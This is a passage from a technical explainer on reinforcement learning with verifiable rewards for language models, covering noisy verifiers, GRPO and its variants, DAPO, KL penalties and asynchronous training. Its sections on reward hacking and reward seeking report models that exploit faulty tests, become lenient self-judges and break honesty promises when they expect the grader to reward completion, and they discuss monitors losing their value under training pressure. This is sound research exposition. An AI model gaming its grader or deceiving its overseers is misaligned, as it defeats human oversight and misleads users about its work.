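Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, describe noisy verifiers with the same formula. The constant $f$ behaves like a baseline and drops out of the average update, so

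$$\nabla J_{\text{noisy}} = (a - f)\, \nabla J$$

With $a = 0.9$ and $f = 0.1$, training moves in the right direction on average but at 80% of the speed. If the two probabilities are equal, the reward contains no information, as with the random rewards given to Qwen2.5-Math. If wrong answers pass more often than correct ones, training makes the model worse. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad and colleagues, 2026) derives the same threshold and reports that in training runs on programming problems with artificially added errors, models stopped improving and began to get worse at about that point.

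However, real verifiers rarely err at random. The table uses the earlier question about the primes below 20, where the model answers 78 with probability 0.5, 75 with probability 0.3, and the correct 77 with probability 0.2. Both faulty verifiers accept 37.5% of the wrong answers.

| Verifier | Gradient for 78 | Gradient for 75 | Gradient for 77 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | −0.10 | −0.06 | +0.16 |
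| Accepts any wrong answer 37.5% of the time | −0.06 | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Always accepts 75, never accepts 78 | −0.25 | +0.15 | +0.10 |

Random errors only slow training. The verifier that always accepts 75 makes the probability of that wrong answer rise faster than that of the correct one, and later training never corrects this because both answers earn the full reward. If the verifier accepted 75 only half the time, the probability of 75 would still rise at first, but would start to fall once the average reward passed 0.5.

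Consistent false negatives can do less harm. If a verifier accepts only fractions, the model learns to write fractions. But if the reference answer is wrong, the verifier rejects every correct answer and rewards the model for making the same mistake as the person who wrote the reference.

One remedy is to estimate the verifier's error rates and correct the update for them. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, object that the estimates require answers already known to be right or wrong, which a developer may not have. The rate of false positives also tends to rise during training as the model learns to pass the checks.

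### Learning only from failures

Many checks can show that an answer is wrong but can't confirm that it is right. For example, a program that passes a valid test may still fail on other inputs. Xu and colleagues measured how unreliable a pass can be by comparing partial checks with the true results for Qwen3-4B. For programs, the partial check used only the *public tests*, the sample inputs and outputs that come with a problem.

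| Task | Check | Wrong answers caught | Passing answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| TACO (programs) | Public tests | 87.9% | 64.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (programs) | Public tests | 89.2% | 24.0% |
| CodeContests (programs) | Public tests | 91.3% | 20.7% |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | Format and allowed values | 34.8% | 73.0% |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | The model looks for errors | 12.5% | 46.3% |

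TACO's tests catch almost nine in ten wrong programs, yet most of the programs that pass are wrong. Only about 6% of the model's programs are correct, so the wrong programs that the tests miss outnumber them. Rejections were much more reliable. By construction, the first four checks rejected only wrong answers, and 95.8% of the answers rejected by the model's own error search were wrong.

Their method, Negative-Only Policy Optimization (NOPO), therefore never raises the probability of a passing answer directly. For each failed answer, it adds the loss

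$$\frac{2}{\beta} \ln\!\left(1 + e^{\beta \Delta}\right), \qquad \Delta = \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\beta$ is a constant and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference model. Minimizing this loss makes the failed answer less likely. The push has strength 1 while the current model and the reference give the answer the same probability, and it fades as the answer becomes rarer than under the reference.

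Lowering the probability of failed answers doesn't determine which other answers become more likely. NOPO therefore multiplies the loss by the fraction of the group that passed. If 4 of 16 answers pass, the 12 failures get a weight of 0.25. If none pass, the weight is zero, because the model has produced no promising alternative for the probability to move to.

On average over the five benchmarks, NOPO raised Qwen3-4B's pass@16 from 46.9% to 52.9%, while GRPO, using the same checks as ordinary rewards, reached 48.9%. The results depend strongly on the number of attempts:

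| Method | CodeContests, pass@1 | CodeContests, pass@512 | LiveCodeBench, pass@1 | LiveCodeBench, pass@512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.0% | 51.1% | 26.0% | 42.3% |
| GRPO | 37.2% | 48.5% | 29.4% | 41.7% |
| NOPO | 26.9% | 67.0% | 25.3% | 50.9% |

Ordinary training on the unreliable rewards was clearly better for a user who takes the first answer. NOPO suits settings where a developer can sample many programs and pick out a correct one. It also did better on unfamiliar problems. After training on CodeContests, its average pass@16 on three other programming benchmarks was 29.5%, compared with 23.3% for GRPO and 23.7% before training.

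False positives may not explain all of this difference. Earlier work cited by Xu and colleagues found that penalizing wrong answers preserves variety in a model's output, so NOPO might keep some of its advantage at 512 attempts even with a perfect verifier. The method also needs checks that catch a good share of the errors. Among the ten combinations of model and benchmark, it came second only on OlympiadBench with Qwen3-8B, where the model's error search caught just 9% of wrong answers.

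### Tasks without a reference answer

Dash and colleagues extended verification to requests with several requirements and no single right answer. A language model turns each prompt into a checklist of yes-or-no criteria. A second model judges each criterion separately, and the reward is the fraction satisfied. In one of their examples, the answer must name Paris, avoid the word "travel" and consist of three bullet points, so an answer that meets two of these requirements gets a reward of 2/3.

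Averaging over $K$ judgments reduces the noise. If the errors are independent, the variance of the reward is at most $1/(4K)$. But partial credit also rewards incomplete answers, which is a bias that averaging can't remove. Dash and colleagues prove a condition under which a checklist brings the update closer to the ideal one than a single overall verdict does. Applied to a wrong answer, a five-item checklist and item judgments that are right 95% of the time, it gives these results:

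- If the answer meets one requirement out of five, the checklist is sure to help when a single verdict would wrongly pass the answer at least 10% of the time.
- If the answer meets four out of five, that figure rises to 64%.

Checklists are therefore a safer choice for telling poor answers from mediocre ones than for telling near misses from full successes.

In experiments, training on checklist rewards improved IFEval scores by up to 11.1 points. IFEval's exact rules were used only in the final evaluation, so the model learned only from another model's judgments.

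Using the same model to write and judge answers is riskier because each update also changes the verifier, so the model can raise its reward by becoming a more lenient judge. In one such run, IFEval accuracy fell from 73.9% to 55.1% within 400 steps while the measured reward rose. Dash and colleagues call this *always-yes collapse*. They countered it by continuing to train the judge on labelled examples and by penalizing a general drift toward approval.

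### Problems of the right difficulty

Even with a good verifier, the model learns nothing from a problem it always or never solves. If all 16 answers in a group get the same reward, that reward is also the group's average, so every advantage is zero. Without a baseline, an always-solved problem would produce nonzero updates, but they would average to zero, like those from the constant reward in translation.

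For a success rate $p$, the chance that 16 answers include at least one success and one failure is $1 - p^{16} - (1-p)^{16}$. The standard deviation of the rewards is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$.

| Success rate | Chance of a mixed group | Standard deviation of reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0% | 0 |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 15% | 0.10 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 81% | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 99.997% | 0.50 |

According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the average reward under GRPO grows at a rate proportional to this standard deviation. The reward would then grow a fifth as fast on a problem with a success rate of 0.01 as on one with a success rate of 0.5. By the $p^2(1-p)^2$ formula for a single weight, the difference would be far larger under plain REINFORCE.

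A developer can sample 16 answers per problem from the starting model and drop the problems with no successes or no failures. This filter sometimes drops problems the model can solve, since a problem with a true success rate of 1% yields no success in 16 attempts 85% of the time. Success rates also change during the run, so a problem that was too hard at the start may become useful later. Repeating the measurement helps, and DAPO continuously applies a similar filter, replacing prompts whose answers all get the same reward.

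The hardest and easiest problems are worth inspecting before they are discarded. A problem that a strong model never solves may have a wrong reference answer, and one that a weak model always solves may have a check that accepts any answer.

Filtering by success rate can also select the wrong problems. Suppose a model can't solve a programming task, but in 10% of its rollouts it finds a way to pass the tests without solving it. The filter keeps the task because it looks moderately hard, and the only rollouts that earn reward are the ones that exploit the tests.

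### Reward hacking

*Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses *reward hacking* to mean behaviour that scores highly without solving the task in the intended way. Reward hacking follows directly from the REINFORCE update, which makes every choice in a high-scoring rollout more likely, whether or not the developer would have approved of it.

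The *Beam Model Technical Report* borrows a formula from population genetics for how fast a behaviour spreads under GRPO. Let $L$ be the log-odds that a rollout shows the behaviour, and $g$ the amount by which its average reward exceeds that of the alternatives, in standard deviations of the group's rewards. Then

$$\frac{dL}{dt} = k\, g$$

where $k$ depends on the training recipe. Suppose honest attempts succeed 20% of the time and a hack always succeeds. While the hack is rare, $g$ is about 2.

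Rarity offers little protection in this model. A hack that starts in 1% of rollouts must gain 4.6 in log-odds to reach 50%, and one that starts in 0.01% must gain 9.2. The second hack is a hundred times rarer, but if $g$ stays constant, it takes only twice as long. However, training has to sample a behaviour before it can reinforce it, and a hack that occurs in 0.01% of rollouts appears on average less than once in 8,192.

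For Beam, a behaviour's frequency after supervised fine-tuning partly predicted its frequency after reinforcement learning. The prediction was more accurate when it also included the behaviour's reward advantage.

Training doesn't always make rewarded behaviour more common, because all behaviours share the same weights. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) studied cases in which longer answers to a given prompt tended to earn less, yet training made answers longer. The output is much more sensitive to weight changes in some directions than in others. One direction was 10 to 100 times as sensitive as most, and moving the weights along it lengthened the answers enough to outweigh the opposing effects. In all three settings, measurements taken before training correctly predicted whether answers would at first become longer or shorter.

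Training can penalize hacks that a monitor flags, but the same update then favours any hack that the monitor misses, so the monitor may become useless later in training. Hu and colleagues instead confine what the model learns from flagged rollouts to a separate set of weights and delete those weights after training. In their experiments, this also prevented some hacks that the monitor could not detect. They tested it only on small models with simple monitors.

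### From hacking a test to seeking reward

A model could learn a different trick for every faulty test, or one general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and producing it. The balance may depend on how varied the training tasks are. If a developer spreads a fixed number of updates evenly over 100 kinds of task, a strategy that works on all of them gets 100 times as much reinforcement as a trick that works on only one.

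*Physics of RL*, a blog post, explores this idea with a toy model in which enough variety in training can make reasoning about reward dominant, even if it is very unlikely at the start. In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues published a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. It describes quantitatively which training pressures make a trait more or less common, so that researchers can test explanations they had mostly argued about in words. The aim is to find out which pressures spread unwanted traits so that developers can address the root cause. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, checked the framework on several training pipelines and models.

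Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that seeks a high reward and one that tries to help the user behave identically whenever the grader rewards helpful behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by changing what a model believes. One copy of the model was fine-tuned on invented documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and users prefer single ones. A second copy was fine-tuned on documents with the preferences reversed. If the first copy then uses double quotation marks more often than the second, the model is following the grader.

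The reversal matters because a model that learned only about the grader might reasonably infer that users wanted the same thing. To test the method, Højmark and colleagues trained versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, each to please either the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified which one each version had learned to please.

They then examined checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users or the company's leadership. Results changed little in comparisons that did not involve the grader.

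One test forced the model to choose between keeping a promise to be honest and completing a task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Told that the grader rewards completion | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint was more honest than the early one when it expected honesty to be rewarded, but much less honest when it expected the opposite. Good results on an ordinary honesty test would therefore have poorly predicted how this model behaves under a different grader.

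Reward hacking can strengthen the tendency. After gpt-oss-120b learned to cheat on tests during training, the average shift toward the grader's preferences grew from 33 to 86 percentage points.

Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested and acknowledge that some unnoticed feature of the documents might favour one side. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, an independent replication attempt, vigji (2026) applied the method to Olmo 3 checkpoints from before and after RLVR and did not find the effect. Training on verifiable rewards evidently doesn't always make a model more attentive to its grader, and no experiment has yet isolated what made the o3 run different.

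## Turning a group of scored answers into one update

Once the verifier has marked, say, eight answers to one problem, the training software has eight rewards and must compute one change to the weights. Most current methods use some version of

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\, c_i \sum_{t=1}^{T_i} \nabla \ln \pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,1}, \dots, y_{i,t-1})$$

Here $G$ is the number of answers in the group, $A_i$ is the advantage of answer $i$, $T_i$ is its length in tokens, and $c_i$ is the weight on each of its tokens. In Williams's rule, every $c_i$ is the same and the advantage is $r_i - b$. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) recovers plain REINFORCE from a similar general algorithm by sampling one answer and setting the baseline to zero. Newer methods choose a different baseline, rescale the advantage, make $c_i$ depend on length, or leave some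 groups out. Many also keep PPO's importance ratio and clipping.

### Where the baseline comes from

A running average of past rewards is the same for every prompt. If it stands at 0.5, a correct answer gets +0.5 even on a problem that the model solves nine times in ten. Several answers to the same prompt give a better estimate of what to expect on that prompt. In 2019, Wouter Kool, Herke van Hoof and Max Welling proposed comparing each answer with the average of the *others*:

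$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G-1} \sum_{j \ne i} r_j$$

This is the leave-one-out baseline that RLOO later used in preference training. It meets Williams's condition because an answer's baseline never includes that answer's own reward.

Suppose two of eight answers are correct. For a correct answer, one of the other seven is correct, so its advantage is $1 - 1/7 = +0.857$. For a wrong answer it is $0 - 2/7 = -0.286$. Subtracting the average of all eight rewards, 0.25, gives +0.75 and −0.25 instead. These are exactly seven eighths of the leave-one-out values, and in general

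$$r_i - \bar r = \frac{G-1}{G}\Big(r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \ne i} r_j\Big)$$

Including an answer in its own baseline therefore breaks Williams's condition but does little harm. It multiplies the average update by $1 - 1/G$ without changing its direction. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, accordingly predicts that leave-one-out will be "slightly cleaner, not different in kind".

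Writing $s_i$ for the score of answer $i$, we can also express the leave-one-out update as an average over pairs of answers:

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_i A_i s_i = \frac{1}{G(G-1)} \sum_{i<j} (r_i - r_j)(s_i - s_j)$$

A pair contributes only if one answer is correct and the other is wrong. With two correct answers out of eight, 12 of the 28 pairs contribute. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, no pair contributes and the update is zero.

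ReMax, which Li and colleagues proposed in 2023, compares the sampled answer with $\hat y$, the answer the model writes when it always picks the most probable token:

$$A = r(y) - r(\hat y)$$

Rennie and colleagues had used this baseline for image captions. Like leave-one-out, it satisfies Williams's condition. With rewards of 1 and 0, the baseline can only be 1 or 0. If $\hat y$ is wrong, a correct sample gets +1 and a wrong one gets 0. If $\hat y$ is correct, a correct sample gets 0 and a wrong one gets −1. This method requires one extra answer per prompt and estimates the success rate more crudely than a group of eight does.

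REINFORCE++, which Jian Hu proposed in 2025, returns to a baseline shared by all prompts, but takes it from the current batch and also divides by the batch's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(\text{batch})}{\operatorname{std}(\text{batch})}$$

It also subtracts a KL penalty from the reward, as PPO does in preference training. Suppose a batch has three prompts, with one, two and four correct answers out of eight. If we ignore the penalty, every correct answer gets an advantage of +1.56 and every wrong one gets −0.64, however hard its prompt was. With this method, the developer doesn't need to sample groups. But if all eight answers to a prompt are wrong, they all get negative advantages, which add noise, whereas a group baseline would give them zero.

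### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), DeepSeek's report on a mathematical model of 7 billion weights. To do without PPO's critic, DeepSeek sampled 64 answers per question and set

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}, \qquad c_i = \frac{1}{G\,T_i}$$

GRPO differs from Williams's rule in both parts: it rescales the advantage, and it averages over the tokens of each answer.

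The rewards in that first experiment came from a learned reward model, whose ratings may vary widely for one prompt and only slightly for another. Dividing by the standard deviation puts them on a common scale. A verifier's rewards already share a scale, so the division mainly changes how much each prompt counts. The table gives the advantages of a correct and a wrong answer in a group of eight.

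| Correct answers | Minus the mean | Leave-one-out | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.875 / −0.125 | +1.000 / −0.143 | +2.65 / −0.38 |
| 2 | +0.750 / −0.250 | +0.857 / −0.286 | +1.73 / −0.58 |
| 4 | +0.500 / −0.500 | +0.571 / −0.571 | +1.00 / −1.00 |
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row the standard deviation is also zero, so software adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero.

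A group's total weight is the sum of the absolute values of its eight advantages. Without division by the standard deviation, a group with one correct answer has 44% of the total weight of a group with four. The division raises this to 66%. The same percentages apply to an easy prompt with seven correct answers. Liu and colleagues call this a difficulty bias. It grows with the size of the group. With 64 answers, the division raises the weight of a prompt with one success, relative to a prompt with 32, by a factor of about four.

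For large groups we can work out what GRPO maximizes. If the model solves a prompt with probability $p$, the average update is proportional to

$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla\, \big(2 \arcsin \sqrt{p}\big)$$

For any single prompt, this objective has the same best policy as the average reward, since both are highest at $p = 1$. But all prompts share the same model parameters, and when prompts conflict, GRPO gives more weight to those the model nearly always or nearly never solves.

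Liu and colleagues removed both the standard deviation and the division by length from GRPO, and called the result Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO done right". Its advantage is $r_i - \bar r$ and its $c_i$ is constant, so it is the same as leave-one-out REINFORCE up to a constant factor.

The evidence on the division is mixed. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) supports it as a way to adapt the step size to the curvature of the objective. The table shows the final accuracy of a model with 1.5 billion weights, averaged over three runs.

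| Method | GSM8K, easy | GSM8K, hard | MATH, level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of each prompt | 97.2% | 87.1% | 58.3% |
| One standard deviation for all prompts | 96.1% | 85.3% | 55.7% |
| Plain REINFORCE | 95.1% | 84.2% | 54.1% |

Repeated runs varied by 0.4 to 1.5 points, so the larger gaps are probably real. *GAGPO* (2026) reports a similar ordering for agents that do household tasks in a text game or shop on a simulated website. In that paper, removing normalization did more harm than any other change to the method, and normalizing over the batch was worse than normalizing within the group.

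In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, Hou (2026) argues that the division also protects training from random verifier errors. Random errors in 10% of verdicts shrink the average gradient to 80% of its size, as calculated earlier, yet a model trained with GRPO on such verdicts kept 91% of the usual gain in one run and 106% in another. Hou argues that the division cancels the shrinkage, but it can't do so on its own, because wrong verdicts leave the standard deviation at 0.5 on prompts with a success rate of one half and raise it on other prompts. Dividing by it therefore doesn't restore the gradient's size. The Adam optimizer, which Hou also mentions, is a more likely explanation because it also rescales the steps.

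### Answers of different lengths

Dividing by length makes the penalty per token smaller for longer wrong answers. Suppose two wrong answers in the two-of-eight group have 100 and 1,000 tokens. GRPO gives each an advantage of −0.58 and divides it by the answer's length. Apart from the common factor $1/G$, each token of the short answer gets −0.0058 and each token of the long one gets −0.00058.

For correct answers the effect is reversed, and each token of a short solution gains more than each token of a long one. Liu and colleagues conclude that GRPO favours short correct answers and long wrong ones. Some of the steady growth in the length of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers during training may therefore have come from GRPO's formula, although many people took it as a sign of deeper reasoning.

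To test this, the team trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO. At first, answers lengthened under both as the reward rose. After the reward levelled off, only GRPO's answers kept growing, and in the final tests its wrong answers were much longer than Dr. GRPO's. The team also found the division by length in five open-source implementations of PPO, although PPO's formula doesn't contain it. They suspect programmers carried it over from pretraining, where it is harmless because every training sequence has the same length.

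Dr. GRPO and DAPO both count all tokens equally. Dr. GRPO divides by a constant, such as the maximum length. This agrees with Williams's rule because the score of an answer is the sum of its tokens' scores. DAPO divides by the total number of tokens in the group. With either method, the 1,000-token answer now has ten times the weight of the 100-token one.

That can also be a drawback, because the gradient is noisiest for long answers. *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026) compared the two kinds of averaging in tasks with many turns, at two learning rates.

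| Averaging | 1.7B, lower rate | 1.7B, higher rate | 4B, lower rate | 4B, higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within each answer | 16.5% | 15.9% | 20.2% | 24.4% |
| Over all tokens | 12.2% | 12.5% | 21.1% | 21.5% |

GRPO's biased average did better in three of the four cases. For the larger model, a comparison at a single learning rate could have favored either method, depending on the rate.

### DAPO's four changes

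*DAPO* (2025) began with a disappointing run. ByteDance and its academic partners applied GRPO to Qwen2.5-32B and scored 30 on AIME 2024, where DeepSeek had reported 47 from the same base model. DAPO keeps GRPO's advantage, including the standard deviation, and makes four changes:

- *Clip-higher* raises PPO's upper limit on the importance ratio from 1.2 to 1.28 and leaves the lower limit at 0.8. Since the upper limit mainly holds back rare tokens, raising it helps the model keep some variety.
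- *Dynamic sampling* draws more prompts until the batch contains only groups with both correct and wrong answers.
- *Token-level loss* weights all tokens in a group equally.
- *Overlong reward shaping* deals with answers that software cuts off at the length limit. Marking them wrong can punish sound reasoning for being slow. DAPO leaves answers of up to 16,384 tokens alone and then subtracts a growing penalty, which reaches 0.5 at 18,432 tokens and 1 at 20,480.

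The team added the changes one at a time. An intermediate version simply ignored cut-off answers.

| Version | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30 |
| + ignoring cut-off answers | 36 |
| + clip-higher | 38 |
| + graded length penalty | 41 |
| + token-level loss | 42 |
| + dynamic sampling | 50 |

Each row's gain depends on the rows above it, so another order might have divided the 20 points differently. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. Averaging over 32 attempts per problem makes the scores steadier, but each version has only one reported score, so gains of one to three points could easily be chance. The token-level loss added only one point, and the team valued it more for stability and healthier growth in response length.

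Dynamic sampling gave the largest single gain without changing the update formula. As the model improves, it answers more prompts correctly on every attempt. These prompts contribute nothing to the update, so the useful part of each batch shrinks unless they are replaced. Replacing them requires more samples per update, but in ByteDance's test the model still reached the same accuracy sooner.

### The KL penalty

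GRPO adds one more term to Williams's rule, a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model. For each token, with $q = \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta$, the DeepSeekMath team computed

$$q - \ln q - 1$$

and added it to the loss with a coefficient of $\beta = 0.04$. The expression is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise.

In preference training, there is a strong case for such a penalty, because a reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data and the penalty keeps the policy close to such text. Liu and colleagues argue that this reason does not apply to a verifier, whose rules work on any text. Dropping the penalty also saves the memory and computation that the reference model needs. The DAPO team also left it out, adding that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point anyway.

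Suppose the penalty applies to whole answers and rewards are 1 or 0. If training ran to its end, the best policy would multiply the reference model's odds of a correct answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about $7 \times 10^{10}$ for $\beta = 0.04$. GRPO's rescaling changes the exact figure, but a penalty of this size hardly limits how accurate the model can become. It also offers little lasting protection against a faulty verifier, since a trick that earns the full reward is favored by the same factor.

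The penalty is still useful to developers who want varied solutions. At its optimum, all correct answers keep the same frequencies relative to one another as in the reference model. Plain REINFORCE doesn't preserve these proportions, and training can continue to shift them until the model produces only one correct answer.

### Training on correct answers only

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning trains a model to imitate its own correct answers, much as plain REINFORCE does with rewards of 1 and 0. DeepSeekMath compared sampling all the answers from the starting model with sampling them from the current model as it changed. The two methods worked about equally well at first, but sampling from the current model was clearly better later in training, when that model differed more from the starting one.

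*A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with more complex related methods, tuning the batch size and learning rate separately for each. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematical benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| Rejection sampling | 52.3% | 25.9% |
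| Rejection sampling with ratio and clipping | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| REINFORCE, rewards of +1 and −1, no baseline | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| PPO | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |
| REINFORCE without uniform groups | 56.4% | 28.5% |

Imitating correct answers, with the importance ratio and clipping added, came within a point of GRPO on both models. It also learned faster than GRPO for about the first 100 rounds, but then its choices became too uniform, progress slowed, and GRPO overtook it.

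The last row drops every prompt whose four answers were all correct or all wrong. Further tests on Llama suggested that removing the all-wrong prompts gave most of the benefit, while dividing by the standard deviation added almost nothing. Without a baseline, an all-wrong prompt produces four negative advantages and pushes the model away from all four answers. Xiong and colleagues conclude that GRPO beats plain REINFORCE mainly because it leaves all-wrong prompts out of the update.

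One of the paper's results fits this explanation poorly. Subtracting the group's mean also gives all-wrong prompts an advantage of zero, yet it did not raise the reward when tested. The two methods still differ on mixed groups. With one success in four, subtracting the mean gives the correct answer +1.5 and each wrong answer −0.5, while only removing all-wrong prompts leaves them at +1 and −1. All-wrong prompts do seem to cause harm when there is no baseline, but it is less certain that they account for most of GRPO's advantage.

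### Training on wrong answers only

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, instead discarded the correct answers. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 problems, with eight answers per problem.

| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
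| Correct answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| Weighted-REINFORCE | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

A model that was never rewarded for a correct answer came within a point of GRPO at pass@1 on both tests. It also kept its pass@256 on MATH, while training on correct answers alone lowered that score by almost six points. On AIME, the differences at pass@256 are only a few problems.

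Williams's formula makes this result less strange. With rewards of 1 and 0, training on correct answers only is REINFORCE with a baseline of 0, and training on wrong answers only is REINFORCE with a baseline of 1. The two methods have the same average update because a constant baseline does not change it. Zhu and colleagues propose Weighted-REINFORCE, which gives correct answers a weight of +0.1 and wrong ones −1. This is REINFORCE with a baseline of $10/11$, up to a constant factor.

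The differences must therefore come from the individual updates and from details such as averaging over length. Rewarding a correct answer raises the probability of its tokens and lowers that of every alternative, including those that lead to other correct solutions. The model then samples the same answer more often, and training rewards it again. Penalizing a wrong answer lowers the probability of its tokens and raises that of the alternatives, with the largest increases for those that were already likely. The penalty barely changes a token whose probability is near 1, so the model keeps using ordinary grammar even though it also appears in wrong answers. Once the model stops making mistakes on a problem, the penalty updates for that problem stop too.

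This works only if the model's next choices are good. Zhu and colleagues say their weighted method suits models with strong prior knowledge, such as Qwen. They also trained Qwen3-4B with its reasoning mode off. Training on wrong answers raised its pass@1 on MATH to 94.0, close to the 94.5 it reaches with that mode on, while training on correct answers did not improve it. The penalties seem to have uncovered an ability the model already had.

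A weaker model may have no good alternative answers, which could explain why prompts with only wrong answers hurt training in Xiong and colleagues' experiments with Llama. The earlier caution about Qwen2.5-Math also applies here, since that model improved even under random rewards.

An independent comparison found a smaller effect. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with both GRPO and Weighted-REINFORCE as part of testing their own method in *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping*. On four mathematical benchmarks, these two methods' scores differed by at most 1.4 points at pass@1 and 1.8 at pass@64. Weighted-REINFORCE, which was meant to preserve variety, had the higher pass@64 on only one of the four.

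Some wrong answers may also be more useful for training than others. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites a finding by Hamdan and Yuret that near misses provide a much stronger learning signal than random errors. It proposes training a separate model to write wrong solutions with plausible reasoning and using those solutions as negative examples.

### Differences under equal tuning

When researchers tune the methods equally and change one component at a time, most variants finish within about four percentage points of each other. That gap is often no larger than the difference between two runs of the same method.

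Hou's study tests single changes most carefully. It trained OLMo-2-1B on school mathematics problems with four modified versions of GRPO, each in two runs. One version divided by a constant instead of by length, one was Dr. GRPO, one reinforced only the correct answers, and one divided by the group's mean reward instead of its standard deviation. Their average accuracies ranged from 49.7% to 53.7%. Dr. GRPO beat the standard method in both runs, by 0.3 and 1.8 points, but this is too little to settle the argument about normalization, because two runs of the same version differed by up to 1.8 points.

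The learning rate and the prompt mattered much more. With the same GRPO formula, a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ gave 52.6%, a rate about three times lower gave 45.4%, and one three times higher gave 37.2% after a mid-run collapse. The prompt mattered most. Three worked examples in the prompt raised the untrained model's accuracy from 0.08% to 18.3%. When Hou trained the model on questions without these examples, it reached 8.9% in one run and 1.3% in the other, because almost every group contained only wrong answers.

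*TTVS* (2026) found similarly small differences on Qwen3-4B when it ran the same training method with GRPO, DAPO and OPO. OPO's baseline is an average of the group's rewards, weighted by answer length. GRPO and DAPO both scored 36.7% on AIME 2024.

These experiments used models with at most 7 billion parameters and fairly short answers. DAPO's 20-point gain came from training a 32-billion-parameter model with answers of up to 20,480 tokens and 16 updates per batch. Cut-off answers and stale samples matter much more under those conditions, so small experiments may understate how much some of the changes help in long training runs.

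For a developer, choosing a method mostly means fixing problems as they appear. *What Broke & Why* recommends starting with plain GRPO. It suggests Dr. GRPO's changes if answers keep getting longer or easy prompts dominate, dynamic sampling if more and more groups are all correct or all wrong, and clip-higher if the model's choices lose variety too early.

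## Correcting for stale and mismatched samples

Every update rule so far assumes that the model being updated generated the answers. In a large training run, a separate program generates them, often with weights that are several updates old. Williams's theorems no longer apply to the resulting updates, and small differences between this program and the training program can ruin a run. Lambert describes reinforcement learning at the leading labs as mostly a problem of engineering, stability and throughput.

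### Why the samples come from a different model

Sampling and training use hardware differently. A sampler produces one token at a time for a changing set of answers, while a trainer runs forward and backward passes over whole answers at once. Developers therefore use a separate *engine* for each, such as vLLM for sampling and Megatron-Core for training, and the engines divide work among processors differently.

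In the simplest arrangement, the sampler and trainer run in turn. Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing*, a survey of 16 open-source training libraries, describes a trainer that can't start until every answer in the batch is finished, so one slow answer delays everything else. When models work as coding agents, some episodes take minutes and others hours or even days. *Asynchronous* training lets the sampler keep generating answers while the trainer updates the model. verl's *Recipe* for a fully asynchronous trainer reports training Qwen2.5-7B 2.35 to 2.67 times faster on 128 processors.

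The approach is older than RLVR. *GAC* (2026) traces it to A3C, which showed that looser synchronization lets reinforcement learning scale better, and to IMPALA, which used importance ratios to correct for the resulting delay.

If the sampler generates an answer with version 100 of the weights and the trainer uses it to update version 108, the *policy lag* is 8. Some systems load new weights into the sampler in the middle of an answer, so different parts of the answer come from different versions. Williams assumed that the weights stay fixed throughout an episode.

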